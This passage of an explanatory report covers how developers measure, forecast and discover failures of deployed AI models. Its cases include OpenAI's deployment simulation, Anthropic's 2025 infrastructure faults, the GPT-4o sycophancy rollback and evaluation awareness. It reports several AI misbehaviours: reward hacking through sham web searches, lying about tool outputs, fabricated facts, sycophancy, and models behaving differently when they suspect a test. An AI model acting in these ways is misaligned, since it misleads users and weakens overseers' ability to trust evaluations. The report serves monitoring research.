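Pinterest handles the problem by treating its specialists' reading of its written policy as the truth. OpenAI does something similar when it counts replies that fall short "under our taxonomies". This makes trends easier to follow if the standard stays fixed, but it also gives the developer some control over the measured rate. Developers could instead publish a separate rate for each defensible standard, which would be more honest about the disagreement but harder for a regulator to use. None of the developers did this in the estimates above.

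### How to report the uncertainty

Even with an agreed standard, developers have no common way of reporting how uncertain a rate is. When a published estimate includes an interval, it usually covers only sampling error. Dobi and colleagues give a formula that also accounts for uncertainty in recall and in the false-positive rate, but Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's bias is large enough to be mistaken for a real change.

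The choice of grader adds uncertainty that such intervals do not capture. On one Pinterest policy, the recall of individual models ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that model graders' ratings of mental health conversations broadly follow human ratings but are systematically higher, which would hide failures. Two developers using different graders could therefore publish different failure rates for identical traffic, each with a narrow interval.

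Readers could compare such figures if each were published with the unit counted, the definition of the failure, the flagged rate before correction, and the number of human labels used to estimate the recall and false-positive rates. Developers could publish most of this without revealing anyone's conversation. It is less clear how they should express doubt about the definition itself, which a confidence interval doesn't capture because the doubt doesn't come from sampling.

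## Whether behaviour has changed, and whether it can be forecast

A failure rate is easier to interpret alongside an earlier one. That baseline is usable only if it comes with the definition of the failure, the traffic sampled, the dates and the grader. Drift from the baseline shows that something is different, but the right response depends on what changed.

### Four reasons for a changed rate

Suppose dangerous medical advice appears in 30 of every 100,000 conversations with an assistant in October and in 50 in January. The developer may have released a new model, or the model may be the same but something around it may have changed, such as the servers or the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation). The users may be different people, or the same people asking different things. The team may also have changed its grader, in which case the assistant may be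 answering exactly as it did before.

A change in what users ask about can alone produce a rise of this size. Suppose medical questions make up 2% of conversations and 1% of the answers to them are dangerous, while other conversations fail once in 10,000. The overall failure rate is then 29.8 per 100,000 conversations. If flu season doubles the share of medical questions to 4%, the rate rises to 49.6, even though the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before. The rise still matters because more people are getting dangerous advice, but going back to the previous model would not help them.

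A new grader can raise the reported failure rate even if the conversations haven't changed. If its false-positive rate is 0.02% and the old grader's was 0.01%, the reported rate goes up by about 10 per 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that OpenAI researchers had to recompute GPT-5's scores on one set of tests because the company's graders had changed since it first published them.

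A team can separate the causes by varying one and holding the others fixed. Running the new grader on old conversations isolates the effect of the grader, and having the new model answer old conversations isolates the effect of the model. Comparing medical questions only with medical questions removes part of the effect of changed users, but this works only for the kinds of question the team thought to separate. To check for the effects of infrastructure, the team can send the same questions to the live servers every hour and look for changes in the answers. These methods require stored conversations and a dated record of every change, and a deployer that rents its model may not have that record.

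A real change can be hard to detect. Suppose a failure rate rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000 conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a team needs about 780,000 conversations from before the rise and as many from after, even if its grader makes no mistakes.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping infrastructure faults rather than to the models themselves.

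On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made the misrouting more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

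The second fault was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using one type of chip. It occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to text that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault emerged when Anthropic removed a workaround it had been using since December 2024. The workaround was for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely next piece of text from the candidates a model picks from. Engineers removed it in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but it had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely candidates quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together. The symptoms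 also changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. On 12 September, Anthropic reported mitigations for every fault and no ongoing issues in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), but the corrected routing did not reach the last cloud platform until 18 September.

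Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and its engineers did spot checks and released changes to small "canary" groups first. Anthropic gives several reasons why these checks failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores the final answer may not detect it. The evaluations were also noisy, and the company admits that it relied on them too heavily. Symptoms differed between platforms, which made the reports look like random variation. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which were often the ones they needed to reproduce a fault. The company also had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two because the change was routine.

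Anthropic's account concerns the quality of answers and reports no effect on safety failures. A rare safety failure would have been even harder to notice. If misrouting had doubled the rate of some dangerous answer from 10 to 20 per 100,000 in the 0.8% of requests it affected, the overall rate would have risen only from 10 to 10.08. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 2.5 billion graded requests from before the misrouting and as many from during it. Comparing requests by type of server would have taken only about 235,000 from each type, but someone would first have had to suspect the servers, and the log would have had to record which server handled each request.

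Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its systems, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, where they could catch a fault like the misrouting.

### Forecasting from old conversations

If a developer can have a new model answer old conversations to find out why a rate changed, it can also do so before release to predict whether the rate will change. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, the company says it has already used the results in deployment decisions. The accompanying study by Williams and colleagues sets out the procedure:

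1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any that matter, then freeze the grading instructions for every item. The rate at which the graders flag the simulated replies is the forecast.
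5. After release, apply the same frozen graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

In the pharmacy example, one of these openings could be the conversation up to the customer's request for ibuprofen. The new model's reply would show whether it warns her about warfarin, and no tester would have to think of the question in advance. Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome also rules out a changed grader, one of the four causes of a changed rate.

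A grader can be inaccurate even if it is kept unchanged. If it wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000, a rise in true failures from 1 to 3 per 100,000 appears as a rise from about 11 to 13, and a forecast of "little change" appears correct. Agreement between forecast and outcome therefore shows that similar shares of replies were flagged in both cases, but not that those shares match the true failure rate.

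The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of the three earlier models in the GPT-5 series. Graders built on GPT-5 checked replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate, help with self-harm and the encouragement of emotional reliance. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool, though one covered signs that the model took the conversation to be an evaluation.

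For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three predictions in advance. The first was that simulation would beat the assumption that each rate had not changed since the previous model. The second was that it would beat a forecast from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of the traffic.

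The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

Simulation did best at predicting whether the rate of disallowed content would go up or down. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate for some type of this content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while predictions based on the Challenging Prompts were correct in 7.

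The gap is real but somewhat overstates simulation's advantage. Three of the baseline's six misses were ties that the researchers counted as errors. These were the extremism cases, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the Challenging Prompts. Nine of the 13 cases come from earlier releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect. A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, simulation got the direction right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

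Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. This error is as large as the smallest change in rate that the researchers classed as large.

Simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing changes. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but it scored slightly worse on average when Williams and colleagues measured how probable each method had made the observed counts. The figures below, from their study, are rates per 100,000 replies.

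| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

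Simulation anticipated that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, the kind of warning a developer wants before release. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. Under the study's scoring rule, the loss from the forecast on fabricated facts almost exactly cancels the gain from the forecast on lying about tools. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking.

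In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for the answer. The sum may well be right, but the user has reason to think, wrongly, that the model looked something up. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what scores well in training instead of what its developers wanted. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the study's search for unlisted failures would have caught it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been off by a factor of about three.

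The forecast error for emotional reliance was smaller but arguably more worrying. The rate was forecast to fall slightly, but it rose to about two and a half times its previous level. Emotional reliance is one of the failures most likely to affect vulnerable people, and the forecast would have falsely reassured anyone using it to make a release decision.

The comparison with the Challenging Prompts also looks weaker in detail. The pre-release forecasts were better in 7 of 9 categories, but an average advantage that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. With the April forecasts, that probability was below 1%. The researchers then found an error in their baseline calculation. Correcting it reduced the advantage to 6 of 9 categories, with a probability of just under 5% that the result arose by chance. They do not treat this result as confirmatory because they made the correction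 after seeing the outcomes. On the third hypothesis, the search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the live one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations as well as from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between GPT-5.4's simulated and actual behaviour on its own conversations must come from the environment, while the change in what users bring must explain any difference in its simulated behaviour between the two sets of openings.

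The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. The worst errors may therefore have an engineering solution, which is encouraging. But the finding also means that one model, given the same kinds of request, can misbehave at very different rates depending on the software around it, much as Claude did in August 2025.

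Changes in users mattered less than the researchers expected, but the three releases came within a few months of each other. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a step change in what models can do, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2.

Rates also varied a good deal from week to week while the model stayed the same, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. The change of model mattered more only in the categories whose rates moved most. Updates to the system prompt during the same months may explain part of the weekly variation, but the study couldn't separate their effects from those of changes in use. A single week is therefore a poor baseline. If a failure rate normally ranges between 8 and 16 per 100,000, a rise from 9 to 14 after a release is weak evidence about the new model. Williams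 and colleagues suggest drawing the openings from the most recent traffic, although they drew their own from a longer period.

The method also replays only one reply. If a new model is warmer or more persistent than the old one, users may respond differently, and the conversation may reach situations that none of the stored openings would lead to. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

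### Agents and public data

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its next action depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and editing files that have since changed. The developer also cannot run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might leak data or break something during the test.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could read what the tools had returned in the original session, run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up past tool calls, and read from network services without changing anything. A separate model then received a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. The separate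 model wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this environment, its misbehaviour rates were close to those in the real sessions. This is a good check of the environment, but it is an easier test than a forecast because the model and tasks were the same in both. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would behave worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't report how that forecast turned out. They included only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. An agent that books travel or moves money depends on outside systems that nobody can copy in this way.

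Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, so the study also tried openings from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

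This is better than one might expect from a dataset that predates every model in the study, and it would let an outsider rank failures roughly from common to rare. But it would rarely be enough to tell whether a new model is safer than its predecessor. The dataset may also work unusually well for OpenAI's models because its conversations come from ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that it works as well for other developers' models.

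### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness casts doubt on any comparison between a model's behaviour in tests before release and its behaviour afterwards. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

They first gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It judged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and 99–100% of those from traditional tests to be tests. The format often revealed that a conversation was a test, for instance through an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out what the model could do.

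A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. The model explicitly considered that someone was evaluating its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in two groups of alignment tests. The third measure, metagaming, covers any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or scored. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and 62% to 76% of conversations in those alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were much closer to real ones than the alignment tests were.

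Newer models appear to be more alert to being evaluated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may still reject it. The 96% is also not comparable with the figures for GPT-5.2, which come from a different model and different tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

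For monitoring, whether a model recognises a test matters less than whether recognising it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the LessWrong contributor cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because without such an estimate a reader can't tell whether to expect more misbehaviour in real use than in the audit, or less.

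OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, reports that models that often engaged in metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Most people would expect the opposite, on the theory that a model behaves best when it thinks somebody is watching. One possible explanation is that a model that takes a scenario for an exercise sees less reason to heed a warning inside it, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test is for explains part of the gap. The result covers one kind of behaviour in one company's models, so it does not show that tests generally exaggerate the danger.

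Deployment simulation avoids many of the cues that give away a test, because the openings are real. But in the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal that the environment is artificial. It says developers will have to make simulations more realistic as models get better at noticing.

### How often to measure, and with what

Rao and colleagues left open how often to monitor and which pre-release measures still work after release, but later evidence allows partial answers.

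How often to check depends on which cause a team is looking for. Infrastructure faults can appear within hours of a change, so it makes sense to check after every change, including routine ones, and to keep running test questions on the live system in between. A weekly check could have missed the worst of Anthropic's misrouting. Changes in use tend to be slower and may be seasonal, so regular checks over many weeks are more useful for detecting them than a quick look after each release.

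For rare failures, the number of conversations a team grades determines how quickly it can detect a change. A team that grades 50,000 conversations a day would take about 16 days to grade the 780,000 needed to detect a rise from 10 to 15 failures per 100,000. If the product handles 100 million conversations a day, that rise adds 5,000 failures a day, or 80,000 before the team can be reasonably confident that anything has changed. Checking more often with the same data doesn't solve this. A team that tests 20 categories every day, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, will get about one false alarm a day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the team would take longer to detect a real change.

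A frozen grader carries over most directly from tests to real use, because the same instructions apply to simulated and real replies. Scores on deliberately difficult prompts carry over less well. They can show that a model has become worse in some respect, but in OpenAI's study they failed to predict the direction of change in 11 of the 27 cases. When models recognize a test, their ranking may hold in real use even if the measured rates do not. In the experiments on warnings, the models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use.

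Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish forecasts in their system cards and later report the actual rates. Comparing the two over several releases would show which measures can be trusted, and it requires little beyond what OpenAI has already built. The company's December account of its alignment measurements describes the method but does not compare forecasts with actual rates for the GPT-6 models.

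## How to find failures nobody has listed

A team can count or forecast a failure only after someone has named it. A failure mode is novel to a monitor if it is missing from the list of failures the monitor was designed to look for, so a behaviour that one company has graded for years may be novel to another company's monitor. Williams and colleagues used a similar definition in OpenAI's deployment simulation study, counting a misaligned behaviour as novel if it fit none of the categories the study already tracked.

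Other problems can look much the same to a team that sees only its own figures. Suppose the pharmacy in the earlier example already has a grader that counts missed drug interactions.

| Situation | Example at the pharmacy | What the grader shows | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare known failure | The assistant misses an interaction once in a million conversations | Usually nothing, because the sample contains no cases | A larger or better-targeted sample |
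| Drift | Missed interactions rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 conversations | A higher rate | The cause of the rise |
| Known failure in a new setting | The assistant misses an interaction during a phone call | Possibly nothing, because nobody tested the grader on speech | A check of the grader on calls |
| Novel failure mode | The assistant tells customers that a pharmacist has approved their order when none has | Nothing, because the grader has no such category | A way to find the behaviour and define it |

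The hardest distinction to make is between a known failure in a new setting and a new kind of failure. A practical test is to give a careful person the existing written definition and the new case. If that person would count the case under the definition, the failure is known and the grader needs fixing; otherwise, the list needs a new entry.

An odd answer counts as a failure mode only if it recurs. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) test for recurrence in *ProbeAgent*. When an agent fails a task, their system proposes a cause and builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, the data or the output format. For instance, if an agent did a calculation but stopped without saving the report, a new task might ask for a database query and a saved file. The researchers attribute the error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks,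 with a minimum of three. If it never recurs, they treat it as specific to the original task.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused this by weakening the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

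OpenAI put the update through automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by staff and an A/B test, which measured ratings and usage among a small number of users who tried the new version. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' vague concerns and released the update.

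The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

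Many people at OpenAI could have named sycophancy as a possible failure of GPT-4o, but none of the measures used to approve a release included it. The failure was new only in the sense that the release checks did not cover it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

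"Novel" here includes failures that people have conceived of but not listed, because a missing category has the same effect on a monitor whatever the reason for its absence. A developer can find gaps like this one by going through its own rules for the model and checking which evaluation covers each. But it can find a failure nobody has imagined only by searching what the model does.

The desk exercise is still worth doing. A year later, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, including the encouragement of delusions and of emotional reliance, but none covers sycophancy in general. OpenAI may well measure sycophancy elsewhere, since it promised after the rollback to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

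The A/B test missed the failure. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which sycophancy tends to raise, so the failure could even register as an improvement.

### Why a clean search is hard to interpret

The general difficulty takes the form of a short argument:

1. A monitor scores only the categories its designers gave it.
2. New models and new uses create failures outside those categories.
3. Nobody can measure the recall of an open-ended search without a list of what there is to find.
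4. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence of unknown strength.

A monitor that checks for a fixed list of failures can miss others, but designers can also make a category very broad. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) used a model to score conversations from 1 to 5 for anything concerning, then compared the scores with flags from the company's narrower safety classifiers. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. Where they disagreed, the researchers found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. Broad graders therefore extend what a monitor can detect, but they depend on the grading model's own idea of what is concerning and might miss a failure that looks like a warm, agreeable reply.

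There is good evidence that new uses bring new failures, though it is less dramatic than one headline figure suggests. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had models write a separate list of failure modes for agents in each of six domains. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both. The average was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 would score if they shared five entries.

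Some of that divergence comes from the method, which reserves part of each list for domain-specific failures. A general list can also do nearly as well in practice. A coding agent solved 70% of its tasks with a list drawn from its own failures and 68% with a fixed list of 14 common failures. For chat, Williams and colleagues know of only one significant novel misalignment across the GPT-5 releases they studied. New failures may be uncommon there, or the searches may be missing them, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

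Recall can't be calculated without knowing the total number of failure modes. Even a complete list of failures would not settle that total, because people can divide the same failures into few modes or many. Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 agent failures and ended up with 536 descriptions of failure modes, about one for every two failures. A coarser grouping would have produced fewer modes and probably a higher recall for any given search. Researchers can still get partial evidence about recall, which would give them some idea of how strong a clean result is.

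Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a serious failure mode nobody has listed, and a search finds nothing. The chance falls to about 4% if the search catches 90% of such modes, but only to about 26% if it catches 20%. A release decision might well depend on this difference, which the team can't determine from the empty report alone.

Williams and colleagues faced this problem with their prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that rate would produce about 20 cases on average, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one would produce fewer than ten cases would be at most 5%.

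That reasoning is sound, but it addresses only whether the sample contains the cases. The researchers also assumed that they would notice any new behaviour with ten or more cases in their audit. They state this assumption openly but did not test it. They found nothing new, so 0.003% is a limit on novel failures only if the assumption is correct. Even then, a behaviour just under the limit would occur almost 2,900 times a day on a service that sends 100 million replies a day.

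### Searching without a list

One approach, used by Clio, is to group similar conversations and examine the groups. Clio extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its language, length and a short summary of what the user wanted. It turns the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and groups nearby embeddings with a standard clustering algorithm. A model then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description. Since a large run can produce thousands of clusters, Clio arranges them in a hierarchy that analysts can explore as a map or a tree. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

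Clustering can reveal patterns that no single conversation contains. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and the company removed them. This case involved misuse by customers rather than misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, because its staff thought they might have missed some risks.

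To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, which covered 18 harmful or unethical topics, it matched 84%. These are good results for sorting but weak evidence of discovery, because although Clio formed the small clusters by itself, the researchers then gave it the correct list of broad topics to assign them to. The topics in the first set also averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test shows little about how well Clio finds rare ones. When Clio generated the broad topics too, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology.

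Clustering conversations by what users ask for can also scatter cases of the same safety failure. Sycophancy, for example, can appear in a conversation about a business plan, a poem or a rash. An analyst could have Clio summarize the assistant's conduct instead, but would need some idea of which aspect to ask about. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove a pattern is absent and is not useful for rare behaviours, including a single case of extreme misuse.

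Another approach is to have models read conversations and judge for themselves what went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used changes in users' mood to narrow the search. Models looked for ChatGPT conversations in which the user became more upset or frustrated, assessed whether the assistant had caused it, and grouped the problems by theme.

In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not specify clearly whether to remove cells or entire rows. The assistant's code removed entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. A grader that saw only the request and the code would have had trouble recognizing the failure.

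Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. Searching these conversations finds violations more efficiently but misses most of them. If mood worsened in a tenth of conversations, that tenth would contain only about 18% of the conversations with violations. The method is also poorly suited to failures that users enjoy. It could find people whom GPT-4o's flattery unsettled in April 2025, but would tend to miss those it pleased, who may have been at greater risk.

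Sheahan offers two pieces of evidence that the models judge well. Without instructions on what to look for, they identified known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. On a test set with expert labels, newer models also found more of the real problems while avoiding false alarms. The test set can only contain problems that people could recognize, so it can't measure how many unrecognized ones the models would find.

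Agents leave long records, or traces, of their actions and what their tools returned. Cemri and colleagues use these traces to build a list of failures for each agent system. A model reads the traces, proposes named failures, then removes duplicates and entries that the traces don't support. Four model annotators apply the draft list to traces it has not yet covered, and the list passes only if their labels agree closely enough. If they don't, the method merges, adds or redefines entries and repeats the test.

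Cemri and colleagues point out that agreement among four models shows that the models can apply the list consistently, not that the list is right, so they also compared the results with expert annotations. Labels from a list built this way agreed with the experts better (kappa of 0.68) than labels from a handwritten list (0.52).

These methods have mostly been tried on benchmark tasks, where success is easy to define. Huang and colleagues, for example, record a failure only when an automatic checker rejects the agent's work. An agent that delivered the right file after deleting someone else's could pass if the checker examined only the delivered file.

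Users can report failures that no existing category covers, and in the GPT-4o case their feedback helped OpenAI reach a conclusion within days. Later that year, Anthropic took much longer to make sense of complaints about its infrastructure faults. Users also can't report a failure they don't notice. The pharmacy customer who got ibuprofen for her father had no reason to complain, because the reply was quick and seemed helpful.

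### Silent failures in a small agent system

The remaining method is for a person to read the system's output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this compares with automated checks. Wu runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs using models from eight providers and sends the results through messaging apps. By June 2026 it had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour.

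Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator showed normal operation. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, a malformed character caused an error in a nightly job that looks for connections among the user's notes, and the error messages replaced the notes' content. The language model treated them as notes and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered the analysis as a routine digest. Each component had worked as designed. Wu classes four of the incidents as fabrications of this kind.

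A person reading the output found roughly 70% of the failures, often from a vague impression, such as that a digest seemed shallow. Wu later spent 30 minutes a week on this reading, which kept finding more failures than the automated checks did. A language model assigned to critique the previous day's output also found real faults, including one fabrication and two bugs in itself.

Wu also reviewed whether the system's automated audit had helped with the first 15 incidents. It had prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the audit had missed the failure because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

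The zero is less striking than it looks, because an incident entered Wu's collection only if the automated indicators had stayed green. The audit could hardly have prevented any of those incidents. The collection therefore excludes failures that the tests caught early, and it also lacks any that nobody has noticed yet. The 12 cases are more informative. They suggest that running the existing checks more diligently would have helped little, because most of the failures lay outside what the checks covered.

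The study covers one system, and its operators, Wu and Anthropic's Claude, judged their own work without independent raters. Claude also helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. Wu warns that the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

A few people reading ChatGPT conversations are unlikely to get similar results, because Wu could read a large share of what the assistant sent and knew what it should contain. Someone who reads 1,000 random conversations a week has a 63% chance each week of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000, but only a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs in 1 in 100,000. The reader also has to recognize the failure, usually without knowing the user or the facts.

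### Estimating what a search missed

Planted failures can test a search, not just a grader. If a team plants 20 kinds of failure and searchers who don't know what they are find 14, the estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. Planted failures can also reveal checks that do nothing. Wu found that 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time, but only after deliberately breaking a rule and noticing that the new check for it raised no alarm.

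The result depends on what the searchers can see. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. Recall measured with a developer's own staff may therefore be a poor estimate of what outside auditors could find. Good recall on planted failures is encouraging, but a deeper problem is that somebody has to think of those failures first, and people worry most about the ones nobody would think to plant.

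Retrospective tests avoid this by using failures that surprised people at the time. A team takes data from before the discovery and checks whether its search would have found the failure. Williams and colleagues ran this kind of test on calculator hacking, the sham web searches that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Their automated audit would have found the behaviour before release, and they call this result "limited positive evidence".

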